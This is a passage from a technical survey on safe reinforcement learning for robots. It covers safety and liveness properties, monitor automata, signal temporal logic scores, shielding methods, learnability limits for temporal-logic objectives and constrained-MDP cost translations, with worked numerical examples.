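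$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\,\beta \in P.$$

A robot that has not delivered its load after a million steps may still deliver it at the next step, so no finite log of its behaviour is enough to refute $\mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}$.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The robot stays at its dock until a job arrives" combines a safety property, that the robot does not leave before a job arrives, with a liveness property, that a job eventually arrives. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part, $\bar P$, contains the runs on which no finite beginning rules out $P$. The liveness part, $L$, contains all runs in $P$ and all runs outside $\bar P$. The runs in both parts are therefore exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued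 to a run in $L$. If some continuation satisfies $P$, that run is in $L$. If none does, the beginning rules out $P$, so every continuation is outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$.

The same paper also proves that if a system has more than one state, every property is a combination of two liveness properties, which makes the first theorem look less profound. Dividing properties into safety and liveness is useful mainly because the two kinds need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer shows that a condition is true at the start and that no possible step makes it false. Lamport's proof for the buffer works this way. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of grid squares between the robot and its goal.

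Chance also affects safety and liveness properties differently. In an MDP with finitely many states, any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero, so a safety property holds almost surely only if no possible run breaks it. A liveness property can hold almost surely even if some possible runs break it. If a gripper picks up a box with probability 0.9 on each attempt, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $0.1^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. The robot almost surely lifts the box eventually, although an endless series of failures is logically possible.

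Random tests can easily miss runs that break a safety property. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to navigate a simple two-dimensional world and examined five of the best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program, which reasons about every possible input, found situations in which each of the five could collide.

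### Why the technical word differs from the everyday one

In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport recalls that he took both terms from Petri nets, which model processes as tokens that move between places. The terms have similar but formally different meanings there. The word "safety" in program verification thus comes from another branch of computer science, not from accident prevention.

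A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies many safety properties, such as never colliding, never entering the aisle early and never exceeding the speed limit. Lamport's proof for the buffer also allows runs in which one of the two programs never gets a turn. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety property cannot require merely that something happen eventually. But a robot whose dock is in front of a fire exit violates the safety property "never block the exit for more than a minute" if it stays there.

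Neither definition mentions harm. Alpern and Schneider count first-come-first-served as a safety property, in which the "bad thing" is handling a request before an earlier one. It is a safety property whether the requests are for print jobs or ambulances.

The alarm rule shows the opposite mismatch. A missed alarm may kill someone, yet $\mathsf{G}(\text{alarm} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{answered})$ is a liveness property. A robot that has left an alarm unanswered for an hour has not violated it, because an answer a year later would still satisfy the formula. Proving all of a system's safety properties, in the technical sense, may therefore prove nothing about whether help ever reaches an injured worker.

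Adding a deadline changes the classification. Each violation of "Every alarm is answered within 300 steps" has a finite witness, namely an alarm followed by 300 steps without an answer. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety, and attributes this to time always moving on. If the clock could stall, the deadline might never arrive. Pnueli (1977) raised the question of whether a system responds within milliseconds or seconds, but limited his logic to whether it responds at all.

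Requirements on physical machines usually have deadlines, so in practice many of them are safety properties in the technical sense, even when they demand action. What such a requirement means then depends heavily on its deadline. For example, a limit of 300 steps for responding may be reasonable when a battery is low but far too long when there is a fire.

### A monitor for the aisle rule

A program can check a safety property during a run by using a monitor automaton, a small state machine that reads events and stores only the information needed for the check. The monitor for $\neg\text{aisle}\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}$ has three states and starts in "waiting".

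| Monitor state | Clearance arrives | Robot in aisle, no clearance at this step | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
| Cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

Suppose a robot loads at its dock, receives clearance, drives to the entrance and goes in. The monitor moves from "waiting" to "cleared" and stays there. If the robot instead goes in one step before clearance arrives, the monitor moves to "violated" on entry, and the late clearance doesn't change that.

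The formula also settles whether entry is allowed on the same step as clearance, which the English sentence leaves open. The weak until allows it, as does the first column of the table. A designer who wants clearance to come strictly earlier has to write a different formula and make that case lead to "violated".

### Why the current physical state is not enough

Suppose clearance is a short radio signal that the robot's physical state does not record after the step when it arrives. On 80% of runs the control room sends the signal while the robot is loading, and on the other 20% it sends none. At the aisle entrance and inside the aisle, the robot's position, speed and load are the same whether or not the signal was sent. A limit on the current physical state must therefore forbid the aisle on every run or allow it on every run, so it cannot separate the runs that break the rule from those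 that obey it.

The robot's policy has the same problem, because a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ chooses actions from the current state alone. If the robot enters with probability $p$, it makes a permitted delivery in a fraction $0.8p$ of runs and breaks the rule in $0.2p$. To keep violations to 1% of runs, it can enter with probability at most 0.05, which limits permitted deliveries to 4% of runs.

The remedy is to add the monitor's state $q$ to the physical state $s$. Let $L(s')$ be the set of basic statements that are true in the new physical state, and let $\delta$ be the transition rule in the monitor's table. The probabilities of the combined MDP are

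$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta\big(q, L(s')\big),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The physical world behaves as before, and the monitor tracks it. The robot at the entrance is now in one of two states, (entrance, waiting) or (entrance, cleared), and its policy can treat them differently. It can enter whenever it is cleared and never otherwise, which gives permitted deliveries on 80% of runs and no violations. In the combined MDP, the rule about order is now a set of forbidden states, all those whose second part is "violated".

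Earlier methods in this field used the same technique by adding a remaining budget or a running total to the state. In program verification, such an addition is called a history variable. Lamport generally prefers proofs without history variables, because what a program does next depends on its current state, not its history. He accepts that they may be necessary when the requirement is about history, as the aisle rule is.

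Sometimes the physical state already contains the history a rule depends on. If clearance were signalled by a lamp that turned green and stayed green for the rest of the run, the per-step rule "never be in the aisle while the lamp is red" would be enough to rule out entering before clearance. If the lamp can turn red again, a robot already in the aisle when that happens breaks the per-step rule but not the rule against entering before clearance.

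The amount of memory a monitor needs depends on the rule. Corsi and colleagues note that many specifications of interest have the form "always $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ contains no temporal operators. A collision rule has this form, so its monitor needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". Their example rule that forbids taking a given action three times in a row needs four states, because the monitor has to count. A deadline needs a longer count. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and has 30 seconds to answer an alarm, the monitor needs 300 states for the age of the oldest unanswered alarm, plus one for no open alarm and one for a violation.

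Each added rule multiplies the memory needed. Ten separate three-state monitors have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Merging all combinations that contain a violation into one state reduces this to 1,025, but that state doesn't record which rule the learner broke.

A monitor of this kind cannot detect that a robot has violated a liveness property, because any finite run could still be extended to satisfy it. For such properties, theorists use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how the structure of a property's Büchi automaton determines whether it is a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture. Giving a learner the automaton's state provides memory, but the learner also needs a suitable reward or a shield to make it obey the property.

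### Signal temporal logic and its score

LTL has no metres or seconds. A designer can define "too close" as a distance below 2 m and express a deadline as a number of steps, but the formula then treats 1.99 m and 0 m as the same event. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measured quantities and clock time. "The distance stays above 2 m for 10 seconds" becomes

$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}\,(d > 2),$$

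where the subscript gives the time window in seconds.

An STL formula can also have a robustness score, written $\rho$, which measures how clearly a run satisfies or violates it. For a single comparison such as $d > 2$, the score at time $t$ is the margin, $d(t) - 2$. The designer builds the score of a longer formula from its parts:

- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" the larger;
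- "always" takes the smallest score in the time window;
- "eventually" takes the largest.

For the distance rule this gives

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10}\big(d(t) - 2\big).$$

If the smallest distance is 2.3 m, the score is 0.3, and if it is 1.8 m, the score is −0.2. The run satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. A score of zero also counts as a violation here because the distance has to stay above 2 m.

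The score also gives a margin for error, so a run that scores 0.3 would still satisfy the rule if every distance were up to 0.29 m shorter. If the sensor can read 0.5 m too high, that score doesn't guarantee that the run satisfied the rule, because the true smallest distance could be 1.8 m. The score also distinguishes a near miss from a crash, so it can measure a learner's improvement before the learner first satisfies the rule.

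For this formula, the score cannot rise during the ten seconds, so once the distance has dropped to 2.3 m, the final score cannot exceed 0.3. This is the numerical counterpart of a finite witness. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) extended the distinction between safety and liveness to properties with numerical values like this one.

The score gives little information about the rest of the run, because the minimum keeps only the worst moment. A robot that stays 1.8 m from a worker for the full ten seconds scores −0.2, and so does one that comes that close for a tenth of a second. The score is also the same whether the obstacle is a person or a cardboard box.

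The score for "eventually" doesn't reflect how early a system meets its deadline. Suppose a robot has to come within 0.5 m of its dock in 30 seconds. A robot that stops 0.2 m away after five seconds scores 0.3, and so does one that stops at the same distance with a tenth of a second left, although a slight delay would make only the second one fail.

A formula that combines different quantities has a further problem, because its score depends on the units. Consider a rule that whenever a person is within 3 m, the robot must slow to below 0.5 m/s within two seconds:

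$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,60]}\big(d < 3 \;\to\; \mathsf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v < 0.5)\big).$$

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score at each moment is the larger of $d - 3$ and the best speed margin in the next two seconds. Suppose two moments in the minute have the lowest scores. At the first, a person is 2.5 m away and the robot slows to 0.4 m/s, for a score of 0.1. At the second, a person is 3.2 m away and the robot keeps moving at 1 m/s, for a score of 0.2. The run gets the lower score, 0.1. If the designer measures speed in km/h instead, the first moment scores 0.36 and the second still scores 0.2, so the second is now the worst moment and the run scores 0.2. Rescaling each quantity, for example by its largest acceptable error, makes the comparison more sensible, but the designer still has to choose the scale.

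STL adds little for events that have no natural margin. For example, a clearance signal either has arrived or has not, so a designer can only assign fixed scores such as 1 and −1, and these don't show the learner that it almost waited long enough.

Averaging the scores of many runs can hide a violation, just as a good average return can hide a crash.

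## How can a learner be held to a temporal-logic specification?

An engineer can turn a temporal-logic formula into a reward and let the agent learn to satisfy the formula, or compute a shield that blocks every action that could lead to a violation. A reward needs no model of the environment, but the agent will violate the formula while it learns. A shield can prevent violations from the first step if someone can describe what the environment might do.

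### Turning the formula into a reward

The monitor automaton provides the simplest reward. The learner works with the combined state $(s,q)$, the physical state plus the monitor's state, and receives 1 at the end of each run in which the monitor has not reached "violated". Without discounting or any other reward, the expected return is the probability of obeying the rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{the run satisfies } \varphi).$$

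Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a construction of this kind for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. If the learner is also rewarded for useful work, the designer again has to choose a penalty. For example, a robot waiting at the aisle without clearance will enter if the reward for a delivery is more than 1.

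If a run has no fixed end, the designer has to give the reward during the run. For "eventually reach the goal", the agent can receive 1 on arrival, but discounting then changes what it learns. Suppose one route always reaches the goal after 100 steps, and another reaches it after 10 steps on half of all runs and never on the rest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reliable route is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and the unreliable one $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.45$, so the agent prefers the unreliable route. It prefers the reliable one only once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.992. Yang and colleagues describe several algorithms with settings like $\gamma$, whose learned policies become optimal for the formula as the settings approach a limit. How close they must be to that limit depends on the environment, which is unknown to the learner.

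The STL score can also serve as the reward, but the policy with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to obey the rule. A policy that scores 2 on 80% of runs and −0.1 on the rest averages 1.58. That is higher than the average of a policy that scores 0.1 every time, even though the first policy breaks the rule on 20% of its runs.

With both kinds of reward, the agent also learns by trial and error. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that putting the formula into the reward does not guarantee that the agent satisfies it early in learning.

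### Building a shield on a small grid

Suppose a warehouse floor has eight squares, and the robot must stay out of the aisle unless clearance has arrived.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | floor | slippery ramp | slippery ramp | aisle |
| Bottom row | floor | floor | floor | floor |

At each step the robot can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. On the ramp, it may slide one square to the right whichever action it chooses. Nobody knows how likely a slide is, or when clearance will come.

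The shield computation treats this as a game in which an opponent controls the slides and the clearance signal. Each position in the game consists of the robot's square and the monitor's state, which is "waiting", "cleared" or "violated".

1. Mark every pair whose monitor state is "violated".
2. Mark every other pair from which each available action could lead to a marked pair. This adds (top 3, waiting), because the robot may slide into the aisle before clearance arrives.
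3. Repeat the second step. This adds (top 2, waiting), because the robot may slide to top 3 while still waiting.
4. Repeat it again. Nothing changes, because on every other square a waiting robot can simply stay where it is.
5. Permit only the actions that cannot lead to a marked pair.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ for the set of pairs that could follow $x$ after action $a$, the marked set grows by the rule

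$$B_{k+1} = B_k \cup \{x : \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\cap B_k \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

The growth must stop because there are finitely many pairs. The finished shield forbids moving right from top 1 and moving up from bottom 2, 3 and 4 while the monitor is waiting, but forbids nothing once clearance arrives.

A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the robot onto the ramp at top 2, since no single step from there leads into the aisle. Once the robot reached top 3, every action would be dangerous. The shield prevents this because every unmarked pair has at least one permitted action, and a permitted action always leads to another unmarked pair.

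### What shielded agents achieved

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used this kind of game to protect agents during and after learning. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must not overflow or run dry. Opening the valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

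A shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The second method also works with a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can learn from a blocked action by receiving either a penalty or the reward its replacement earned. With either signal, the policy may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

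They compared agents with and without shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a moving opponent | no crashes | a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path; the others settled for worse ones |
| Driving round a block | no contact with walls | the shielded car never crashed and learned faster; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
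| Seaquest, a submarine video game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | shielding left the score unchanged and prevented violations |
| Water tank | level and valve rules | all agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

In a second grid world, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, while a shielded one did. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments. But all the tasks were simulations, and the shields had good information. In Seaquest, for example, the agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator.

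The main drawback of shielding, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include everything relevant that the environment could do. Suppose the first square of the top row in the grid were slippery too, but the model left this out. The shield computed above would still let a waiting robot stand there, and the robot could slide from square to square into the aisle. Including events that never happen is safe but makes the shield stricter than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would leave a real chance of a violation whatever the agent did next.

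### Allowing a small probability of violation

A shield of this kind blocks an action even if the chance of a violation is one in a billion. If every useful action carries some risk, the agent can do almost nothing. Probabilistic shields therefore allow actions with a small risk of violation, computed from a probabilistic model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest, an existing program for computing shields, to Gymnasium, a standard interface for learning environments. Pranger and Könighofer argue that researchers have seldom used shields because the tools did not fit into ordinary learning programs and the models required expertise in formal methods. With TempestPy, the user supplies a model in the PRISM language, a safety property, a risk threshold, and a function that translates the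 agent's observations into states of the model. The toolchain generates the models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, but users must write them for other environments.

The library computes the risk of each action as

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state. The shield permits the actions whose risk is within the threshold. If there are none, it falls back on the least risky ones.

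This calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not enforce this. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which a robot passes three points in turn. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or a detour with none. At the third, it has to accept a 10% chance. The risk of taking the first shortcut and then acting safely is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If the robot survives, the second shortcut carries the same risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 therefore permits both, but a robot that takes both crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

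The obvious remedy is to keep an account of the risk over the whole run. Heck and colleagues prove that even this cannot achieve everything an engineer might ask for. They consider two requirements:

- whatever the agent proposes, the shielded agent violates the rule with probability at most $\nu$;
- the shield never interferes with an agent whose own policy already meets that limit.

For $\nu = 0$, the classical shield meets both. For any limit $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can meet both.

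Their proof for $\nu = 0.5$ uses a robot that a coin toss sends to one of two buildings. In each building, the robot can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a crash. An agent that would crash in only one of the buildings has an overall crash probability of 0.5, which is within the limit, while an agent that would crash in both has a probability of 1. Suppose the robot is in the east building and the agent proposes the dangerous action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with an agent that would have acted safely in the west. If the shield permits it, it must block the dangerous action in the west to keep the total at 0.5, which interferes with an agent that would have acted safely in the east. A single run visits only one building, so the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other.

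Heck and colleagues propose shields that give up part of one requirement. An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would act as safely as possible in situations this run does not visit. It permits every safe policy, but in the example it also permits a crash in both buildings. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible in those situations, so it keeps to the limit but blocks both crashes. A saturated shield allows the dangerous action in one building and blocks it in the other. It meets the limit exactly, and allowing any further policy would exceed it.

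Safe shields can also be built from experience. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices that the agent proposed, as long as even the most dangerous policy it would then allow still meets the limit. These additions must wait until the next run, because a shield that updated itself immediately would permit the dangerous action in whichever building the robot entered, and a reckless agent would be certain to crash.

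The table shows two of their simulations, each with an agent trained without regard to safety. The first number is the probability of a violation, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 0.2 | Power management, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.479 |
| Classical | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 77% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 0.240, 100% | 0.479, 100% |
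| Built during operation | 0.160, 54% | 0.047, 84% |
| Built beforehand from recorded choices | 0.200, 66% | 0.050, 85% |

In these tests, the shield that limited each action separately allowed every choice, and the agents broke their limits. The new shields kept the agents within their limits and were more permissive than the classical shield. They are harder to set up because they require a complete and correct MDP and, in most of the tests, needed about 40,000 construction steps to get close to their maximum permissiveness.

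### What a learner can guarantee without a model

If nobody can supply a model, the agent has to learn from experience which actions break the rule. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on what any algorithm can then promise. They use a standard criterion called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ that the user chooses, the algorithm must return a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

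$$\mathbb{P}\big[V(\hat\pi) \ge V^* - \epsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $V(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's probability of satisfying the formula and $V^*$ is the highest achievable probability. The number of samples may grow with the size of the environment and with $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, but only polynomially, and the promise has to hold in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

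They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula. "No collision in the next 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "never collide" is not, because a robot that hasn't collided yet could still collide later.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction and repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. One of them takes it to a safe bay with probability $p$ per attempt, and the other causes a collision with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. The best policy always chooses the safe action and never collides, while a robot that always chooses the other will almost surely collide sooner or later. Until one of these events has happened, A and B look identical, and the robot can only guess. The probability of seeing at least one event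 in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, and Yang and colleagues derive from this a minimum number of samples:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For 95% confidence, this is 22 samples if $p = 0.1$, about 2,300 if $p = 0.001$, and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the robot does not know $p$, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. A perfect simulator that let the agent try any action in any state would not help, because the theorem covers that case too.

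A deadline removes the difficulty because it limits the number of steps in which a rare event can occur. If $p$ is one in a million, a robot that always chooses the wrong action for 1,000 steps has only a 0.1% chance of a collision. Over an endless run, the same mistake makes a collision almost certain.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem and a second one. The algorithms needed more samples when informative events were rarer. They did eventually learn good policies, which is consistent with the theorem. Under the theorem, an agent can still learn, but there is no guarantee that it will have done so after a known number of samples.

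### Ways to recover a guarantee

The theorem concerns agents that start without knowledge of their environment, so it does not contradict a shield's guarantees. In the junction example, a shield with a model of which action could cause a collision could forbid that action on the first attempt, even if the model contained no probabilities.

Less knowledge can also be enough for a guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that has one if the user declares the smallest transition probability in the environment. If no possible event at the junction has a probability below 0.01, 459 attempts at one action without a collision would show with 99% confidence that the action cannot cause one. An engineer may know the smallest probability for a simulator or a game with dice. For pedestrians or worn brakes, the engineer would have to guess it, and the guarantee would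 depend on that guess.

Replacing "never" with a finite period is often realistic, since robots work in shifts and their batteries run down. A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so "no collision during the shift" is finitary. The number of samples needed may depend on the formula, and a long horizon can make it very large. Another option is an algorithm that reports the best tolerance it has reached within a time limit, although this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

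Discounting works much like a soft deadline, because events far in the future hardly count. Yang and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the discounted versions of LTL objectives are learnable in the PAC sense for any fixed setting. Such a guarantee would apply only to the discounted objective, so in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent could meet the guarantee perfectly by choosing the route that fails half the time.

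### Meeting deadlines during learning

Yüksel and colleagues use known dynamics to enforce STL rules with finite deadlines from the start of training. In one of their simulations, a robot must visit one of two moving charging stations at least once in every window of 90 time steps, but is rewarded for monitoring a different region. A filter based on an extension of control barrier functions corrects the robot's movements when time is about to run out.

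For a single target, the filter tracks the spare time

$$b = \tau - \frac{D + v_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ is the distance to the target, $v_{\text{target}}$ is the target's highest speed, and $u_{\max}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the highest speeds of the robot and of any disturbance, such as wind. If a charger is 30 m away and can move at 0.5 m/s, it could be 60 m away after 60 seconds. A robot that can do 2 m/s against a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s would need 40 seconds to cover that distance, so it has 20 seconds to spare for exploring. With several targets, the filter plans an order of visits and allows for the later deadlines too.

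During learning, the robot satisfied the charging rule 99.56% of the time, and 95.2% of the time when the rule also required timed visits to two randomly moving targets. The failures were mainly late arrivals, which occur because the filter relaxes its condition when the robot cannot move fast enough. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the lateness, but the bound depends on how far the filter had to relax. A short delay may not matter for a survey flight, but a drone whose battery ran out before it reached the charger would crash. The simulated robots could change direction instantly, and the method would need further work for vehicles that cannot.

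### Changing the rules during operation

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a safety rule. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute a shield in advance for each possible obstacle and combine the relevant ones during the run. The combined shield starts with the actions that all of these shields permit. It then removes any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. In their navigation tests, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

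Combining shields in this way relies on the fact that every enforceable safety property has a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any other shield for that property allows. Liveness properties have no such shield. If a robot must eventually return to its dock, a shield can always permit one more step of delay, but permitting delay at every step would let the robot stay away forever.

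*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which a shield keeps goals reachable but does not force the agent to pursue them. The specifications use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for specifying what the system must do if the environment meets certain assumptions. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1), compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL.

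One of their tests concerns a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield has no permitted action. The program then pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. If no controller can meet all the rules under the weaker assumption, the program also weakens a rule. Here, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. Finally, the program computes a new shield.

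The table gives the results after training, in an environment where high water and methane could occur together. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed program computed from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

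The fixed shield had worked on every training run, so its failure came entirely from the broken assumption. The adaptive shield's 100% refers to the repaired rules, which allow the mine to stay flooded while methane is present. To ensure that the water could always be cleared eventually, Georgescu and colleagues had to add an assumption that methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps. The repair program reports which rule it has weakened, but it has no input from the mine's owner on whether flooding is the lesser danger.

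## Do the definitions agree, and can one be translated into another?

Suppose a company has trained four policies for a delivery robot and must choose one. The company considers it unsafe for the robot to collide with something or to enter an aisle before the control room has cleared it.

| Policy | Return | Rule broken | Mean | Variance | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 on 99% of runs, −100 on the rest | collides on the runs that return −100 | 98 | 396 | 60 |
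| B | 40 or 120, equally likely | none | 80 | 1,600 | 40 |
| C | always 50 | collides on every run | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| D | always 90 | enters before clearance on every run | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If the company wants the highest mean return with at most 0.02 expected collisions per run, the best choice is A. If no run may ever include a collision, only B and D qualify, and D has the higher mean return. If the robot must also wait for clearance, only B qualifies. Yet B has the highest variance and the lowest average return over its worst 5% of runs. By both measures, B is worse than a policy that collides on every run, even though B is the only policy that breaks no rule.

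Variance and CVaR use only the returns, and D's return does not show whether clearance had arrived. The two rules concern only events, so they ignore how much B's return varies between runs. That variation may mean only that fewer parcels arrive on some days, or it may mean that a hospital gets its medicine late on half the days.

The company could try to reconcile the definitions by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a policy breaks a rule. To make B the best policy by mean return, the penalty must exceed 1,800 for a collision and 10 for early entry. To make B the best by the average of the worst 5% of returns, it must exceed 100 for a collision and 50 for early entry. No penalty makes B the best by variance. C and D break their rules on every run, so a penalty lowers all of a policy's returns by the same amount and its variance stays at zero.

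Whether one definition can replace another depends on what the designer needs to preserve, which may be the best policy, the set of permitted policies, or the ranking of all policies. Some translations preserve one of these but not another.

### An order rule as a cost

A temporal safety property translates well into a cost. The designer adds a monitor automaton to the state and charges a cost of 1 at the step when the monitor moves to "violated", and 0 at every other step. The monitor never leaves that state, so a run's total cost is either 0 or 1, and without discounting

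$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{the run breaks the rule}).$$

A limit of 0.01 on the average cost therefore permits exactly the policies that break the rule on at most 1% of runs. In the table, D has an average cost of 1 for the order rule, and the other three have 0. Any method for constrained MDPs can handle such a cost if the policy can also use the monitor's state.

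The translation does not preserve the number of violations, because it counts only the first. It also does not work for liveness properties, because there is no step at which a run has definitely violated one.

Forbidding certain actions in certain places, instead of using the monitor, can forbid too much. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that is more likely to malfunction after two right turns in a row. Whether the robot may turn right at a given spot therefore depends on how it got there. A ban on right turns at that spot would also prevent them on visits when they are harmless.

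Chen's alternative is a supervisor, an automaton that follows the sequence of actions and blocks an action only when the sequence so far makes it a violation. This also helps the agent learn. In a grid where the agent may not move right twice in succession, it can reach one square by two paths, and the supervisor blocks a move to the right after only one of them. So over many runs the agent can still try every action in that square, which it must do to learn each action's value.

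Some order rules prevent the agent from ever trying certain moves in certain places. If the agent may move right only after two moves up, it can never move right in the two lowest rows, so it never learns what those moves are worth. For known, deterministic environments, Chen proves a necessary and sufficient condition for the agent to learn the same optimal values as it would without the rule. Those values don't reflect the rule, so the agent may still need the supervisor after training.

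### Counting violations instead of runs

Limits on the number of violations and limits on the chance of any violation are related by the union bound. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, then

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in U \text{ for some } t\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}_\pi[s_t \in U] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t \in U]\Big].$$

The probability that a run contains a violation is at most the expected number of violations per run, because a run with three violations counts once toward the probability and three times toward the expected number. If the expected number is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of runs contain a violation.

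However, a limit on the chance of any contact does not guarantee the same limit on the expected number of contacts. Suppose a robot gets wedged against a shelf on one run in 200 and registers 100 contacts each time. Its chance of any contact is 0.005, but its expected number of contacts is 0.5. The robot therefore satisfies a chance constraint of 0.01 but violates a limit of 0.01 on the expected number.

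The bound also assumes that every violation counts equally, whereas most learning methods discount later ones. Mestres and colleagues calculated how much this weakens the guarantee. They start from a target $\delta$ for the chance of a violation, spread it evenly over the $T+1$ steps of a run, and discount both the costs and the limit. A policy that meets the resulting limit breaks the rule with probability at most

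$$\delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and 500 steps, the bound is about 0.13 for $\gamma = 0.999$ and about 3 for $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used for the robots.

Penalizing only the first violation in each run, as the monitor does, would make the expected number of penalties equal the chance of a violation. But a single penalty per run gives the learner little feedback. Mestres and colleagues suspect this is why learning tended to stall when they limited the chance directly. The number of violations is often the better training signal even when the owner cares about the chance, which tests can measure separately.

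### Limits that depend on what they judge

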